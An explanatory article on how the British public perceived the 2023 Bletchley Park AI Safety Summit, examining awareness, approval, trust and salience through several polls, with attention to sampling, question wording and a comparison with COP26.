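# British public awareness of and reactions to the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

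## The summit and the surveys taken around it

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, had called the summit, and he spoke about it to the public as well as to other governments. A week beforehand, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) offered listeners "the peace of mind that we will keep you safe". Polling companies questioned the British public about AI throughout that autumn, and a few asked about the summit directly. They did nearly all of this polling before the delegates arrived.

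### What the summit was

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the previous week's warning by dozens of experts that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do.

The organisers confined the agenda to "frontier AI". The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A separate government discussion paper explained that in 2023 this chiefly meant large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The organisers were most concerned about misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with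 a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other international bodies and to domestic policy, although delegates discussed wider social harms anyway. This choice matters for reading the polls because people who told pollsters that AI threatened their jobs were worried about something the organisers had treated as peripheral.

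The government planned for around 100 participants, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150. The UK government's attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 foreign governments, the United Nations, universities, research institutes and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Alibaba and Tencent. The public had a smaller role. People could submit questions online to Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, and Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, and watch the opening speeches by livestream. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* records that more than 100 signatories of an open letter asked for communities and workers to have a voice. After the closing session, Sunak held a public conversation with the businessman Elon Musk.

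On the opening day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They resolved to study the risks together and left each country free to regulate in its own way. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms, which are statements of intention and carry no penalties. Several participants argued at the summit that such voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

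Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models and researching their dangers. Sunak announced it on 26 October and launched it at the summit. Its first task was to prepare to assess the models due in 2024. Delegates also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and agreed to meet again. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit programme*, 2024), and France hosted the one after that.

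In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". A week later, ministers told both Houses that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Both statements were the government's assessments of its own work. Public opinion of the summit is harder to determine, partly because pollsters can ask about it in several ways that measure different things.

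### Awareness, approval, trust and salience

Awareness means whether a person had heard of the summit before a pollster mentioned it. Approval means whether they thought it right or important for Britain to host it. Trust means whether they expected Sunak, the government or the AI companies to handle AI well. Salience means how readily AI comes to mind as an issue and how high it ranks against others.

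A hypothetical nurse in Swansea has never heard of the summit when a polling company tells her that the government is bringing countries and companies together to discuss the risks of AI. Asked whether it is important that Britain host the event, she says it is very important, because the idea sounds sensible and she has been given no reason to object. Asked next whether she trusts the government to manage those risks, she says no, because of its record on hospitals. A month later, another company asks her which problems politicians should work on, and she doesn't think of AI. Her answers are sincere and consistent, yet she scores high on approval and low on everything else. An editor who saw only her first answer could report strong backing for the summit.

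Other questions are easy to confuse with these four. Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) asked people to pick the best description of their knowledge of AI, from knowing a lot about it to never having heard of it. This measures familiarity with the technology, and a software engineer could know a great deal about AI without having heard of the Bletchley summit.

Concern also differs from salience. *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023), a study for the research company Public First, asked about both. For salience, respondents chose three issues on which politicians should be doing more, from a list that included AI, NHS waiting lists and energy bills. For concern, they agreed or disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without having to weigh it against other issues. Even the list can overstate salience, since it presents AI to people who might not have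 thought of it themselves.

YouGov's *How much confidence do you have* (2023) measured confidence in the ability of "current and future UK governments" to regulate AI, so a respondent who disliked Sunak but had hopes for his successor had to combine two opinions in one answer.

The survey review *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

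### How pollsters find their respondents

Most commercial polls use an online quota panel. The polling company invites enough people from a pool of volunteers to fill targets for characteristics such as age, sex and region, then weights their answers. Public First, for example, uses a method called raking, in which a program adjusts how much each respondent counts until the sample matches the population on age and sex, then on region, then on social grade, and repeats these steps until the sample matches on all of them at once. Polling this way is quick and cheap, but weighting corrects only for characteristics the company has measured. A 70-year-old who volunteers for internet surveys may well be more at ease with computers than other 70-year-olds, and that difference could matter a good deal in a survey about AI.

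Verian (2026), a research company, recruits its random probability panel by drawing a sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list and admitting only people who live at them, so nobody can volunteer. Verian says the method is relatively expensive but ordinarily produces better samples and data than a panel any adult can join. NatCen, a social research institute, recruits its panel from people who took part in earlier random surveys. It interviews some members by telephone, which helps it reach people who would not fill in a web form. Households can still decline the invitation, so random selection reduces self-selection but does not eliminate it.

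Ipsos owns a panel of this second type, KnowledgePanel UK, which the UK government used for a survey of AI skills in early 2024. The two large Ipsos surveys on AI from September 2023 and March 2024 probably used it too, judging by their size and inclusion of 16- and 17-year-olds.

However a pollster finds its respondents, chance affects who ends up in the sample. The margin of error expresses how far chance alone could move a figure:

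margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number interviewed. The square root gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. If 50% of a sample of 2,000 people gave an answer, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, whose square root is about 0.0112. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between about 48% and 52%.

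The margin of error is 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 5,000. For a subgroup of 300, such as the young adults in an ordinary poll, it is 5.7 points, so small differences between age groups are unreliable. The formula assumes a simple random sample. Weighting usually widens the true margin somewhat, and for a volunteer panel the figure is a convention that excludes any error caused by who chooses to take part.

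### Sponsors and question wording

A poll's margin of error does not account for the choice of questions, where the sponsor has most influence. The sponsor typically decides the subject, approves the wording and chooses which results to put in the headline. Several sponsors that autumn had a stake in the answers. ControlAI, a group campaigning for strict limits on advanced AI, published *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) a week before the summit. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, asked about a government-backed AI safety institute. The results appeared on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced one. Labour Together, a think tank close to the opposition Labour Party, contrasted the public's worries with those of what it called Sunak's "elite group". PoliticsHome's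 *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* was journalism timed for summit week. Dupont used the Public First polling to support a set of policy recommendations.

The figures can still be accurate, since the polling company, not the sponsor, draws the sample, and firms such as Public First and Savanta belong to the British Polling Council, whose rules require members to publish their questions and data tables. But the percentages can also depend on how the questions are worded. Deltapoll, working for the government centre, asked people whether they agreed that "powerful AI should be tested by independent experts to ensure it is safe". This statement includes a reason to agree and mentions no drawbacks, which makes it somewhat hard to disagree with.

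Dupont gives a candid example of how much a question's format affects the answers. One poll asked respondents to tick which technologies on a list were likely to exist within 30 years, and a second asked directly about a computer program as intelligent as a human. Far fewer people ticked the program on the list than called it likely when asked directly. Question order matters as well. Public First asked about regulation after showing people a list of AI's possible benefits and risks, which gave them considerations they might not have had in mind beforehand.

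### The surveys in order of fieldwork

Ten surveys are most relevant to how the British public saw the summit and the risks it addressed. Some cover the United Kingdom and others only Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland, home to about 3% of the UK population.

| Fieldwork | Pollster | Sponsor or publisher | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 August 2023 | Public First | Public First, for Dupont | 2,012 | UK adults |
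| 5–7 September 2023 | Public First | Public First, for Dupont | 2,003 | UK adults |
| 14–20 September 2023 | Ipsos | Ipsos | 5,098 | UK, aged 16 and over |
| 9–13 October 2023 | Deltapoll | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 1,090 | UK adults (one of nine countries) |
| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov | ControlAI | Unconfirmed | British voters |
| 26 October 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | 2,805 | Adults in Great Britain |
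| Late October 2023, exact dates unconfirmed | Savanta | PoliticsHome | 2,060 | UK |
| Around the summit, dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Labour Together | Unconfirmed | British public |
| 13–14 November 2023 | Ipsos (political poll) | Ipsos | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 21–27 March 2024 | Ipsos | Ipsos | 5,150 | UK, aged 16 and over |

Only two of the ten surveys certainly took place after the summit: the Ipsos political poll, less than a fortnight later, and the Ipsos survey of March 2024, more than four months later. Publication dates can be misleading. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) appeared in November, but its interviews took place in September. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* came out in summit week, but its interviews took place on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech announcing the institute. YouGov had asked the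 same questions in May, so its results can show how opinion changed in the months before the summit, but not afterwards.

To detect an effect of the summit, a pollster would need to ask the same question in the same way before and after it. Ipsos' September and March surveys come closest. The technical note in Ipsos' *People are uncomfortable with AI replacing human judgement for high-stakes decisions* confirms their dates and sizes. Since chance affects both samples, the margin of error on a change between them is larger than on either figure alone, about 1.9 points for an answer near 50%. The surveys were also six months apart, long enough for new AI products, other news and people's own use of chatbots to move opinion in either direction.

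Official surveys provide little evidence of public awareness of the summit or reactions to it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI PADAI Tracker Wave 3 Infographic* draws on Savanta's interviews with 4,225 UK adults between 11 and 23 August 2023. The Office for National Statistics collected responses between July and October and released its results just before the summit (ONS, 2023). The government's KnowledgePanel survey of 1,189 adults took place after the summit, from 29 February to 7 March 2024, but it covered how people use AI and which skills they think they need.

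## How many people had heard of the summit

No British pollster appears to have asked people between October and December 2023 whether they had heard of the summit. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much* presents the Savanta poll but gives no figure for awareness. Neither does YouGov's article from summit week, nor *AI-pocalypse?*, Middleton and Innes's report for Labour Together, published during the summit. The surveys that Deltapoll and YouGov ran for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and ControlAI ended almost two weeks or more before the summit opened, so an awareness question in either would have measured only the effect of advance publicity.

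### Why approval figures cannot stand in for awareness

In the Savanta poll, 76% of respondents thought it was important for the UK to host the summit. The question itself mentioned the summit, so the 76% could include people who had not heard of it before the poll.

A little algebra shows how much the figure leaves open. Let a be the share of people who had already heard of the summit, A the approval rate among them, and U the approval rate among everyone else. Then:

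overall approval = a × A + (1 − a) × U

The poll gives only overall approval, which is not enough to work out how many people had heard of the summit. Suppose that 20% had heard of it, and that 88% of them approved, along with 73% of the rest. Overall approval would be 0.2 × 88 + 0.8 × 73, or 76%. It would also be 76% if 80% had heard of the summit, with approval at 80% among them and 60% among the rest. These inputs are invented, and many others would give the same result.

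The 9% of respondents who called the summit neither important nor unimportant also do not show how many people had heard of it. Some of them may have followed the preparations closely without forming an opinion, while people who first learned of the summit from the questionnaire could still call it important. To measure both awareness and approval, a pollster would first ask whether respondents had heard of the summit, then describe it to everyone and report approval separately for those who had heard of it and those who had not.

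### Press and broadcast coverage

The summit reached the main news programmes. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group coordinated the open letter asking for communities and workers to have a voice. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances*, a log of the letter's publicity, lists 49 numbered entries from 30 October to 6 November. Spokespeople for Connected by Data appeared on the BBC's six o'clock and ten o'clock television news, on LBC radio, on Vanessa Feltz's TalkTV show and on a BBC service that feeds eight regional radio stations. The log also includes the Daily Mail, the Guardian, Sky News and the Morning Star.

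This was only the coverage that one group of critics attracted, so the total must have been larger. Ministers also wanted a wide audience. Connected by Data's round-up of the week includes an article by Michelle Donelan in the Sun and her appearance on the BBC's Sunday politics programme. King Charles spoke at the end of the opening session.

The log is weaker evidence of how many people in Britain noticed. Many of its entries are foreign outlets, such as the Houston Chronicle, Africa News and the Economic Times of India, and others are trade publications, such as HR Grapevine and Telecoms.com. It gives no audience figures for any outlet. The only count of people is about 4,600 unique visitors to the letter's website. Even if all of them had been British, that would be fewer than one in 10,000 UK adults, but hardly anyone needed to visit a campaign website to learn about the summit, because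 it was on the evening news.

Accounts of what the coverage contained also differ. YouGov's article described the media as "once again replete with warnings" about the future of the human race. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, instead described prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cures for cancer. Connected by Data found that articles published before the summit tended to dwell on who had been left out, the narrow focus on frontier AI and the manoeuvring between governments. All three could be right about different outlets or days, but none is based on a systematic count of stories.

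The content of the coverage matters because people can see a report about an event without noticing what the event was. A viewer might remember an item about driverless cars, or the prime minister interviewing Elon Musk, and still answer "no" when a pollster asks if they have heard of the AI Safety Summit.

Search data would not show how many people had heard of the summit either. Google Trends, the usual source, scores a search term from 0 to 100 relative to its own peak in the chosen place and period. A score of 100 on 2 November would mean that the term made up a larger share of British searches that day than on any other day in the period, but it would not show how many people had searched for it. Those people would include journalists, civil servants and people in the AI industry, while anyone who saw the summit on the television news and did not look it up would be missed.

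### What people remember from the news

The closest thing to an open question about recent news is in the government's annual tracker survey of attitudes to data and AI, which Savanta runs. Savanta asks people whether they have read, seen or heard anything in the past six months about data being used, and then to describe the story in their own words. But the question is about data, not AI, and its timing is wrong for the summit.

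Interviews for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* ended in early September 2023, before the summit. Interviews for the next edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), began on 15 July 2024. The six months it asked about reached back only to January, after the summit, so even respondents who remembered Bletchley would have had no reason to mention it.

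In December 2023, a month after the summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation announced that 95% of people had heard of AI, up from 89% the year before. This figure doesn't show how many had heard of the summit, because the interviews took place in August and the question was about AI itself. Self-rated knowledge of AI doesn't show this either, and it barely changed. Ipsos found that 25% of people claimed to know at least a fair amount about AI in September 2023 and 26% in March 2024.

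The tracker is more useful for showing how little people may remember about something they say they have heard of. In August 2023, 48% of the online sample reported coming across a news story about data, but more than a third of them could not remember what it was about, leaving roughly three in ten adults with a particular story in mind. A year later, 44% reported coming across a story, and over half of them could not remember what it was about. If a pollster had asked about Bletchley, some of the people answering "yes" would probably have had an equally faint memory of it.

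The stories people remembered were often recent or local. In 2023 they frequently mentioned data breaches at the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the Electoral Commission, both in the news during the interviews. In 2024, 51% of people in Northern Ireland recalled a story about data, compared with 44% in England. A question about the summit would therefore have worked best in the first days of November 2023, and a survey the following spring would probably have missed people who had heard of it but since forgotten.

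People who seldom use the internet seem to have followed this kind of news at least as well as everyone else. In the 2024 survey, Savanta interviewed people with very low digital engagement by telephone, and 49% of them recalled a story about data, five points more than in the online sample. The telephone sample is small (only 209 people in the previous edition), so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that these people missed news of the summit, especially as television and radio covered it.

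### What commentators expected

The week after the summit, Gill judged it a success for Sunak but "not one that is likely to be much noticed by the electorate". This is the most direct contemporary statement about public awareness, but it is an informed opinion, and Gill cited no survey of what voters had noticed.

The New Statesman's Freddie Hayward took a similar view of AI as a political issue. In *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, published on the summit's second day, Hayward (2023) predicted that the cost of living and the economy would dominate politics over the next year. Hayward thought voters who could not pay their bills were unlikely to be excited by how much computing power each party planned to buy. The article cited a Survation poll, but it was about whether technology companies should put safety ahead of speed.

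Polling that Public First carried out that August and September provides some evidence for this view. Dupont reports that 4% of respondents put regulating new technologies such as AI among their three priorities for politicians, compared with 50% for NHS waiting lists. Respondents were also unfamiliar with much of what the delegates would discuss. Of the AI risks that Public First listed, only fake photos and videos were familiar to a majority, and relatively few people knew of the concern that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

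It seems likely, then, that few people were following the summit closely. Those who weren't may still have heard of it, just as people with no interest in football usually know when the World Cup is on.

### A comparison with COP26

Pollsters did ask about awareness of COP26, the much larger United Nations climate summit that Britain hosted in Glasgow in November 2021. YouGov asked the public repeatedly, starting with *Only one in five think the conference will result in significant action*, and the University of Cambridge published results from a similar question.

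| Time of polling, 2021 | Published by | Share who had heard a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| August | YouGov | 23% |
| August | University of Cambridge | 28% (had read or heard "much") |
| October | University of Cambridge | 31% (had read or heard "much") |
| Days before the opening | YouGov | 49% |
| Before the conference, exact date not given | YouGov | 58% |
| The day after it closed | YouGov | 60% |

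Awareness of COP26 grew quickly in the final weeks before the conference and then barely changed while it was going on. YouGov found the same pattern in concern about the environment. The share of people who named it as one of the country's most important issues rose from 30% in mid-October to 39% just before the conference opened, and was still 39% shortly after the talks ended. Even after about two weeks of talks, four in ten people did not report having heard a fair amount about the conference.

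Fewer people probably heard a great deal or a fair amount about Bletchley than about COP26, though it is impossible to say how many fewer. Bletchley was short, small and the first event of its kind, whereas COP26 was the 26th in an annual series. The environment was also an established public concern. Just before COP26, YouGov noted that the environment regularly came third in its tracker of important issues, with around a third of people putting it in their top three. Public First's 4% for regulating new technology comes from a different question and a different list, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

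Awareness of Bletchley could still have exceeded the 60%, because YouGov's measure required more than having heard of the event. In August 2021, 23% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about COP26, 32% had heard a little and 40% had heard nothing at all. Counting everyone who had heard something raises awareness to 55%. A comparable question about Bletchley could have found that few people knew a fair amount about it but many more had heard of it.

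Hosting also raised awareness. In the University of Cambridge's August results, 28% of British adults had read or heard much about COP26, compared with 17% in France, 9% in Sweden and 7% in Germany. Awareness was higher still in Scotland, where 73% had heard a great deal or a fair amount just before the opening, against 49% across Britain. Because Britain also hosted the Bletchley summit, the British public probably heard more about it than people in other countries did. There is less reason to expect a local effect as large as Scotland's, since Bletchley was a small invited meeting and COP26 was a huge international conference.

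Young adults were the most likely to name the environment as a top issue, yet at the close of COP26 only 35% of 18- to 24-year-olds had paid a great deal or a fair amount of attention to it, compared with 64% of people aged 65 and over. Interest in the subject evidently mattered less than other factors, perhaps including how often people watched or read the news. If the same was true in 2023, older Britons were the most likely to have heard of the AI summit, although they reported a much poorer understanding of AI than young people did in a YouGov poll that October.

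## The Savanta poll: approval of hosting the summit

Savanta's poll for the political news site PoliticsHome is the most direct evidence of what the British public thought about the summit. Of the 2,060 people polled across the UK, 76% said it was important for the country to host the summit and 15% said it was not.

### How Savanta ran the poll

PoliticsHome did not give the exact questions, and no data tables for the poll appear to be public, so readers cannot check the wording or see how supporters of each party answered.

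Savanta's other polls from those weeks give a good idea of its method. Savanta's *Westminster Voting Intention* (2023) drew on online interviews with 2,043 UK adults between Friday 27 and Sunday 29 October, weighted by age, sex, region and social grade. Savanta's *Cost of Living Poll* (2023), another PoliticsHome commission, used the same weighting for interviews with 2,278 adults the following weekend. The file names suggest that these were consecutive rounds of an omnibus, a regular survey in which several clients buy space for their own questions. If the AI questions went into the same omnibus, people probably answered them over a weekend in October, among questions on unrelated subjects. That weekend could have fallen before Sunak's speech of 26 October.

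The question's wording matters more to the 76% approval figure than sampling error or who took part. With a sample of 2,060, the margin of error is 1.8 points, which gives a range of about 74% to 78%. Savanta's volunteers may differ from the public in ways that weighting misses, but that error would have to reach 26 points to bring support down to half.

### What "important" measures

A person can call an event important without approving of it. The campaigners behind the open letter to Sunak called the summit "a missed opportunity", according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*. They clearly thought the summit mattered, and could have told Savanta it was important while objecting to the guest list and the agenda.

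People can also approve of an event without finding it important. An EU official told PoliticsHome that the G7 group of wealthy democracies already had a process for discussing AI, so Europe might not have needed another conference, "but here we go and I think: why not?" A voter who felt the same way might have answered "not important" and been counted among the 15%.

People could also consider the summit important without expecting it to succeed. One senior Conservative MP thought it was a "great idea" but was sceptical about how much impact it would have. Savanta's question, as PoliticsHome describes it, would not distinguish this MP from someone who expected the delegates to solve the problem.

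The question also combined two ideas, that such a summit should take place and that Britain should host it. Some respondents may have cared about AI safety but not the venue, while others may have liked having world leaders come to Britain, whatever the subject. Pollsters usually let people choose between "very" and "fairly" important, but PoliticsHome gives only a single total. If most of the 76% chose "fairly", support was much milder than the headline implies.

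The question, as PoliticsHome reports it, also didn't mention a downside or an alternative, such as leaving the work to the G7. A July 2024 poll by Public First did include a downside. It asked people to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant that countries like China took the lead. Responsible development won by only 43% to 39%. The subject was different, so the result can't be used to estimate how far support for the summit would have fallen, but it shows that opinion can be closely divided when caution has a stated downside.

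People also tend to agree with what a pollster suggests. In an article on its question-wording experiments, YouGov describes the argument that agree/disagree questions inflate support, particularly among people who know little about the topic or have no strong opinion. Savanta seems to have asked about importance instead of agreement, but respondents face a similar temptation to go along with the question, and few of them were experts. 26% said they knew what AI was and could confidently explain it, and 65% said they knew what it was but couldn't confidently explain it.

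The poll contains a rough check on this tendency. Savanta asked how important it was for each of seven large economies to attend. Brazil came last, but 63% still called its attendance important, only 13 points below the share who approved of hosting the summit. Hardly anyone in Britain can have had a firm opinion about Brazil's role in AI safety, so many of the 63% were probably applying a general rule that more countries are better, or just giving the agreeable answer.

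People who believe that a global technology needs global rules have a good reason to want Brazil at the summit, so subtracting 63 from 76 would not give the real level of support. Respondents were also willing to give negative answers. About 300 said that hosting the summit was not important, and around half the sample said that they did not trust the government on AI. Even if 30 of the 76 points came from people with no real opinion, the remaining 46% would still outnumber those who said "not important" by three to one.

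The poll is therefore good evidence that few people objected to Britain hosting the summit, but much weaker evidence that many people cared about it.

### China's invitation

China's invitation to the summit had caused a public row. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw it. The Independent reported that she was "deeply disturbed" by the decision to invite China and accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy" on AI's risks without one of the leading countries in the field. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that many of the critics came from the prime minister's own party. One of them, the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith, told PoliticsHome that he understood the wish to bring everybody together to set rules but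 regarded China as a "malign actor".

The public seems to have sided with Sunak on China's attendance. In the Savanta poll, 73% said it was important for China to attend and 14% said it was not. Only slightly more, 78%, said it was important for the United States, Britain's closest ally, to attend.

These answers don't show that people were relaxed about China. A voter who shared Duncan Smith's view of the country could still want its officials to attend, reasoning that rules for dangerous technology are of little use if a dangerous state ignores them. Savanta also listed China among major economies, including Japan, Germany, France and India, which may have led people to think more about its size than its government. The 73% would probably have been lower if the question had included Truss's objection alongside Sunak's defence.

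Because the row was mainly among Conservatives, the views of Conservative voters would be particularly useful. PoliticsHome reports only one comparison by party, which found that people who voted Conservative and Labour in 2019 were equally likely to see AI as positive or negative. This comparison shows no party divide over the technology, but voters may still have divided along party lines over China, or over a summit so closely associated with a Conservative prime minister.

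### What people wanted discussed

Savanta asked whether the government should focus more on the opportunities of AI or on its risks. The most popular answer was both equally, at 46%, followed by opportunities at 25% and risks at 18%. The question, as PoliticsHome reports it, concerned the government's focus in general, so the low figure for risks does not necessarily imply opposition to a summit about safety. A person could want a balanced policy overall and still think it sensible to spend two days on the dangers. "Both equally" is also an easy choice for anyone without a settled opinion.

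The answers suggest that Sunak would have gained little by presenting AI purely as a threat. Ministers seem to have thought the same, because in the days before the summit they made several announcements about using AI in the health service and in overseas aid.

Savanta also asked which of six possible harms, taken from the government's 2023 AI white paper, Britain should most urgently raise with other countries at the summit. National security came top with 31%, ahead of human rights, personal safety, fairness, privacy and agency, and societal wellbeing. This was a clear preference, since random choice would have given each harm about 17%, but more than two-thirds of the sample did not choose it.

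National security was probably the closest match on the white paper's list to the organisers' concern about the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks. Respondents could not choose loss of control, the other half of the summit's agenda, because the list did not include it.

The poll's questions about worry have the same gap. Savanta asked about bias and discrimination, global inequality, elections, jobs, and crime and online safety, but not about biological weapons or uncontrollable systems. Crime and online safety worried 73% of people, and employment prospects worried 70%. PoliticsHome described these as two of the most immediate risks to the public, in contrast to the longer-term risks on the summit's agenda. The results don't show whether people were less worried about biological weapons or uncontrollable systems.

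It is also unclear what respondents thought the summit would cover. PoliticsHome reported that it would deal with "frontier risks" such as bioweapons, rising unemployment and poverty, and societal unrest, but the organisers had left mass automation mostly to other forums. If Savanta described the summit to respondents in similar terms, some of the 76% were endorsing a broader meeting than the government had planned, and one closer to their own worries about work.

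### Who had too much say

The poll's results on the role of technology companies were less favourable to the government. Savanta asked whether each of several kinds of organisation had too much or too little influence over AI policy.

| Organisation | Too much influence | Not enough influence | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| UK government | 31% | 23% | 46% |
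| Charities and civil society organisations | 19% | 26% | 55% |

Almost seven times as many people thought the technology companies had too much influence as thought they had too little. The companies' influence was also one of the main complaints about the summit. In July, the Labour shadow minister Alex Davies-Jones had told PoliticsHome of a worry that the "big players" would write the rules in their own favour, and the open letter's signatories objected to the dominance of "narrow interests". Most of the public agreed with the critics about the companies' power, though only a small minority shared their view on China.

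Respondents agreed more with the complaint than with the campaigners' proposed remedy, which was to give more seats to charities, unions and community groups. Only 26% thought that charities and civil society had too little influence, and 19% thought they had too much. More than half chose neither answer, perhaps because they had never considered what part a charity might play in AI policy.

Another odd result is that 31% thought the government had too much influence, even though making policy is its job. Some of them may have wanted independent experts to take charge, and others may have disliked the people in office.

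### Backing the summit while distrusting its host

Savanta found that 38% trusted the government to develop policies to reduce the risks of AI, while 51% did not. On making sure that Britain benefited from the opportunities, 40% trusted it and 48% did not. Those who distrusted the government very probably outnumbered those who trusted it on both questions. PoliticsHome called people "split" on the benefits, but the eight-point gap is about twice the margin of error for such a difference. When YouGov (2023) asked a different question, only 13% expressed confidence in the ability of UK governments to regulate AI.

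One might suppose that the people who backed the summit were the ones who trusted the government. Arithmetic rules this out as a full explanation. If 76% of the sample thought hosting was important and 51% distrusted the government on AI's risks, the two groups add up to 127%, so they must overlap by at least 27% of the sample:

minimum overlap = 76% + 51% − 100% = 27%

At least a third of the summit's supporters therefore distrusted the government on the risks it had called the summit to discuss. The true proportion was probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who did not call the summit important also distrusted the government. Only 38% of all respondents trusted the government on risk, so even if all of them backed the summit, they would make up only half of its supporters.

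Enthusiasm for AI cannot fully explain the support either. While 39% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on Britain's society and economy, 24% expected a negative effect. By the same reasoning, at least 37% of the sample thought hosting the summit was important without expecting AI to benefit the country.

Optimism varied by age, sex and region. Half of 18- to 34-year-olds expected a positive effect, compared with 26% of people aged 55 and over. Men were more optimistic than women, by 45% to 32%, but women were only slightly more likely to expect harm (25%, against 23% of men) and were more often neutral or unsure. In London, 52% were optimistic, compared with 30% in Wales, but a sample of this size would normally include only about 100 people in Wales, so the real gap could be ten points wider or narrower. PoliticsHome gives no such breakdowns for the question about hosting.

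People could want the summit and still distrust the government. Those who doubted that ministers could manage AI alone might have been glad to see other countries and outside experts involved, and may also have felt that almost any action was an improvement. Ipsos found that most people thought governments and technology companies were doing too little to regulate AI, and that about seven in ten wanted Britain to lead on AI safety.

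A less flattering explanation is that hosting a meeting requires very little of a government, and people can welcome it without believing it will lead to anything. Savanta's results fit both explanations, and each probably applied to some people.

The combination is common beyond Bletchley. In their survey review, Dreksler and colleagues describe broad public support for governing AI but often only low to middling trust in the institutions involved. In Britain, the distrust also continued after Sunak left office. In January 2025, after his Labour successor Keir Starmer had announced a series of AI policies, the polling company Survation asked 1,072 British adults whether they trusted Starmer to ensure that AI benefited society as a whole. Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 35% did and 55% did not. The wording differs from Savanta's, so the figures do not prove that trust had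 fallen. But they are close enough to Savanta's to suggest that much of the distrust in 2023 had little to do with Sunak personally or with the summit.

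## The government's own survey: support for testing AI and for a safety institute

Between 9 and 13 October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults online about AI safety for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It also interviewed more than 1,100 people in each of eight other countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. While Savanta asked about the summit and who should attend, Deltapoll asked about the dangers on the summit's agenda and a remedy that Sunak was about to propose, a government-backed body to test powerful AI.

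### What people in Britain and elsewhere said

| Statement or proposal | UK | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe | 76% | UK and Singapore, 76% | Japan, 59% |
| Support for a government-backed AI safety institute | 62% | Italy, 65% | Japan, 51% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Between 40% and 56% | South Korea, 56% | Germany, 40% |

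Britain and Singapore tied for the highest support for testing AI, with the United States close behind. Dreksler and colleagues report that 76% of people in the UK agreed and 6% disagreed, compared with 73% and 7% in the US. The margin of error on the difference between the two countries is about 3.6 points, so chance could explain the British lead. Chance could also explain Italy's three-point lead over Britain on support for a safety institute. Japan trailed Britain by 17 points on testing and 11 on the institute, and chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large.

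The British and American samples differed more over technology companies. In the UK, 42% trusted the companies to ensure that their AI was safe and would not harm society, while 50% did not. Americans leaned slightly the other way, by 48% to 44%. Ministers seemed to have this kind of distrust in mind when they launched the institute at the summit. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, they promised to make sure that developers were "not marking their own homework".

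Fewer people supported the institute than independent testing, so at least 14% of the UK sample wanted experts to test powerful AI but did not support a government-backed institute to do it. Some may have disliked the government's involvement, since about half of Savanta's respondents distrusted the government on AI. Others may have seen no need for a new organisation.

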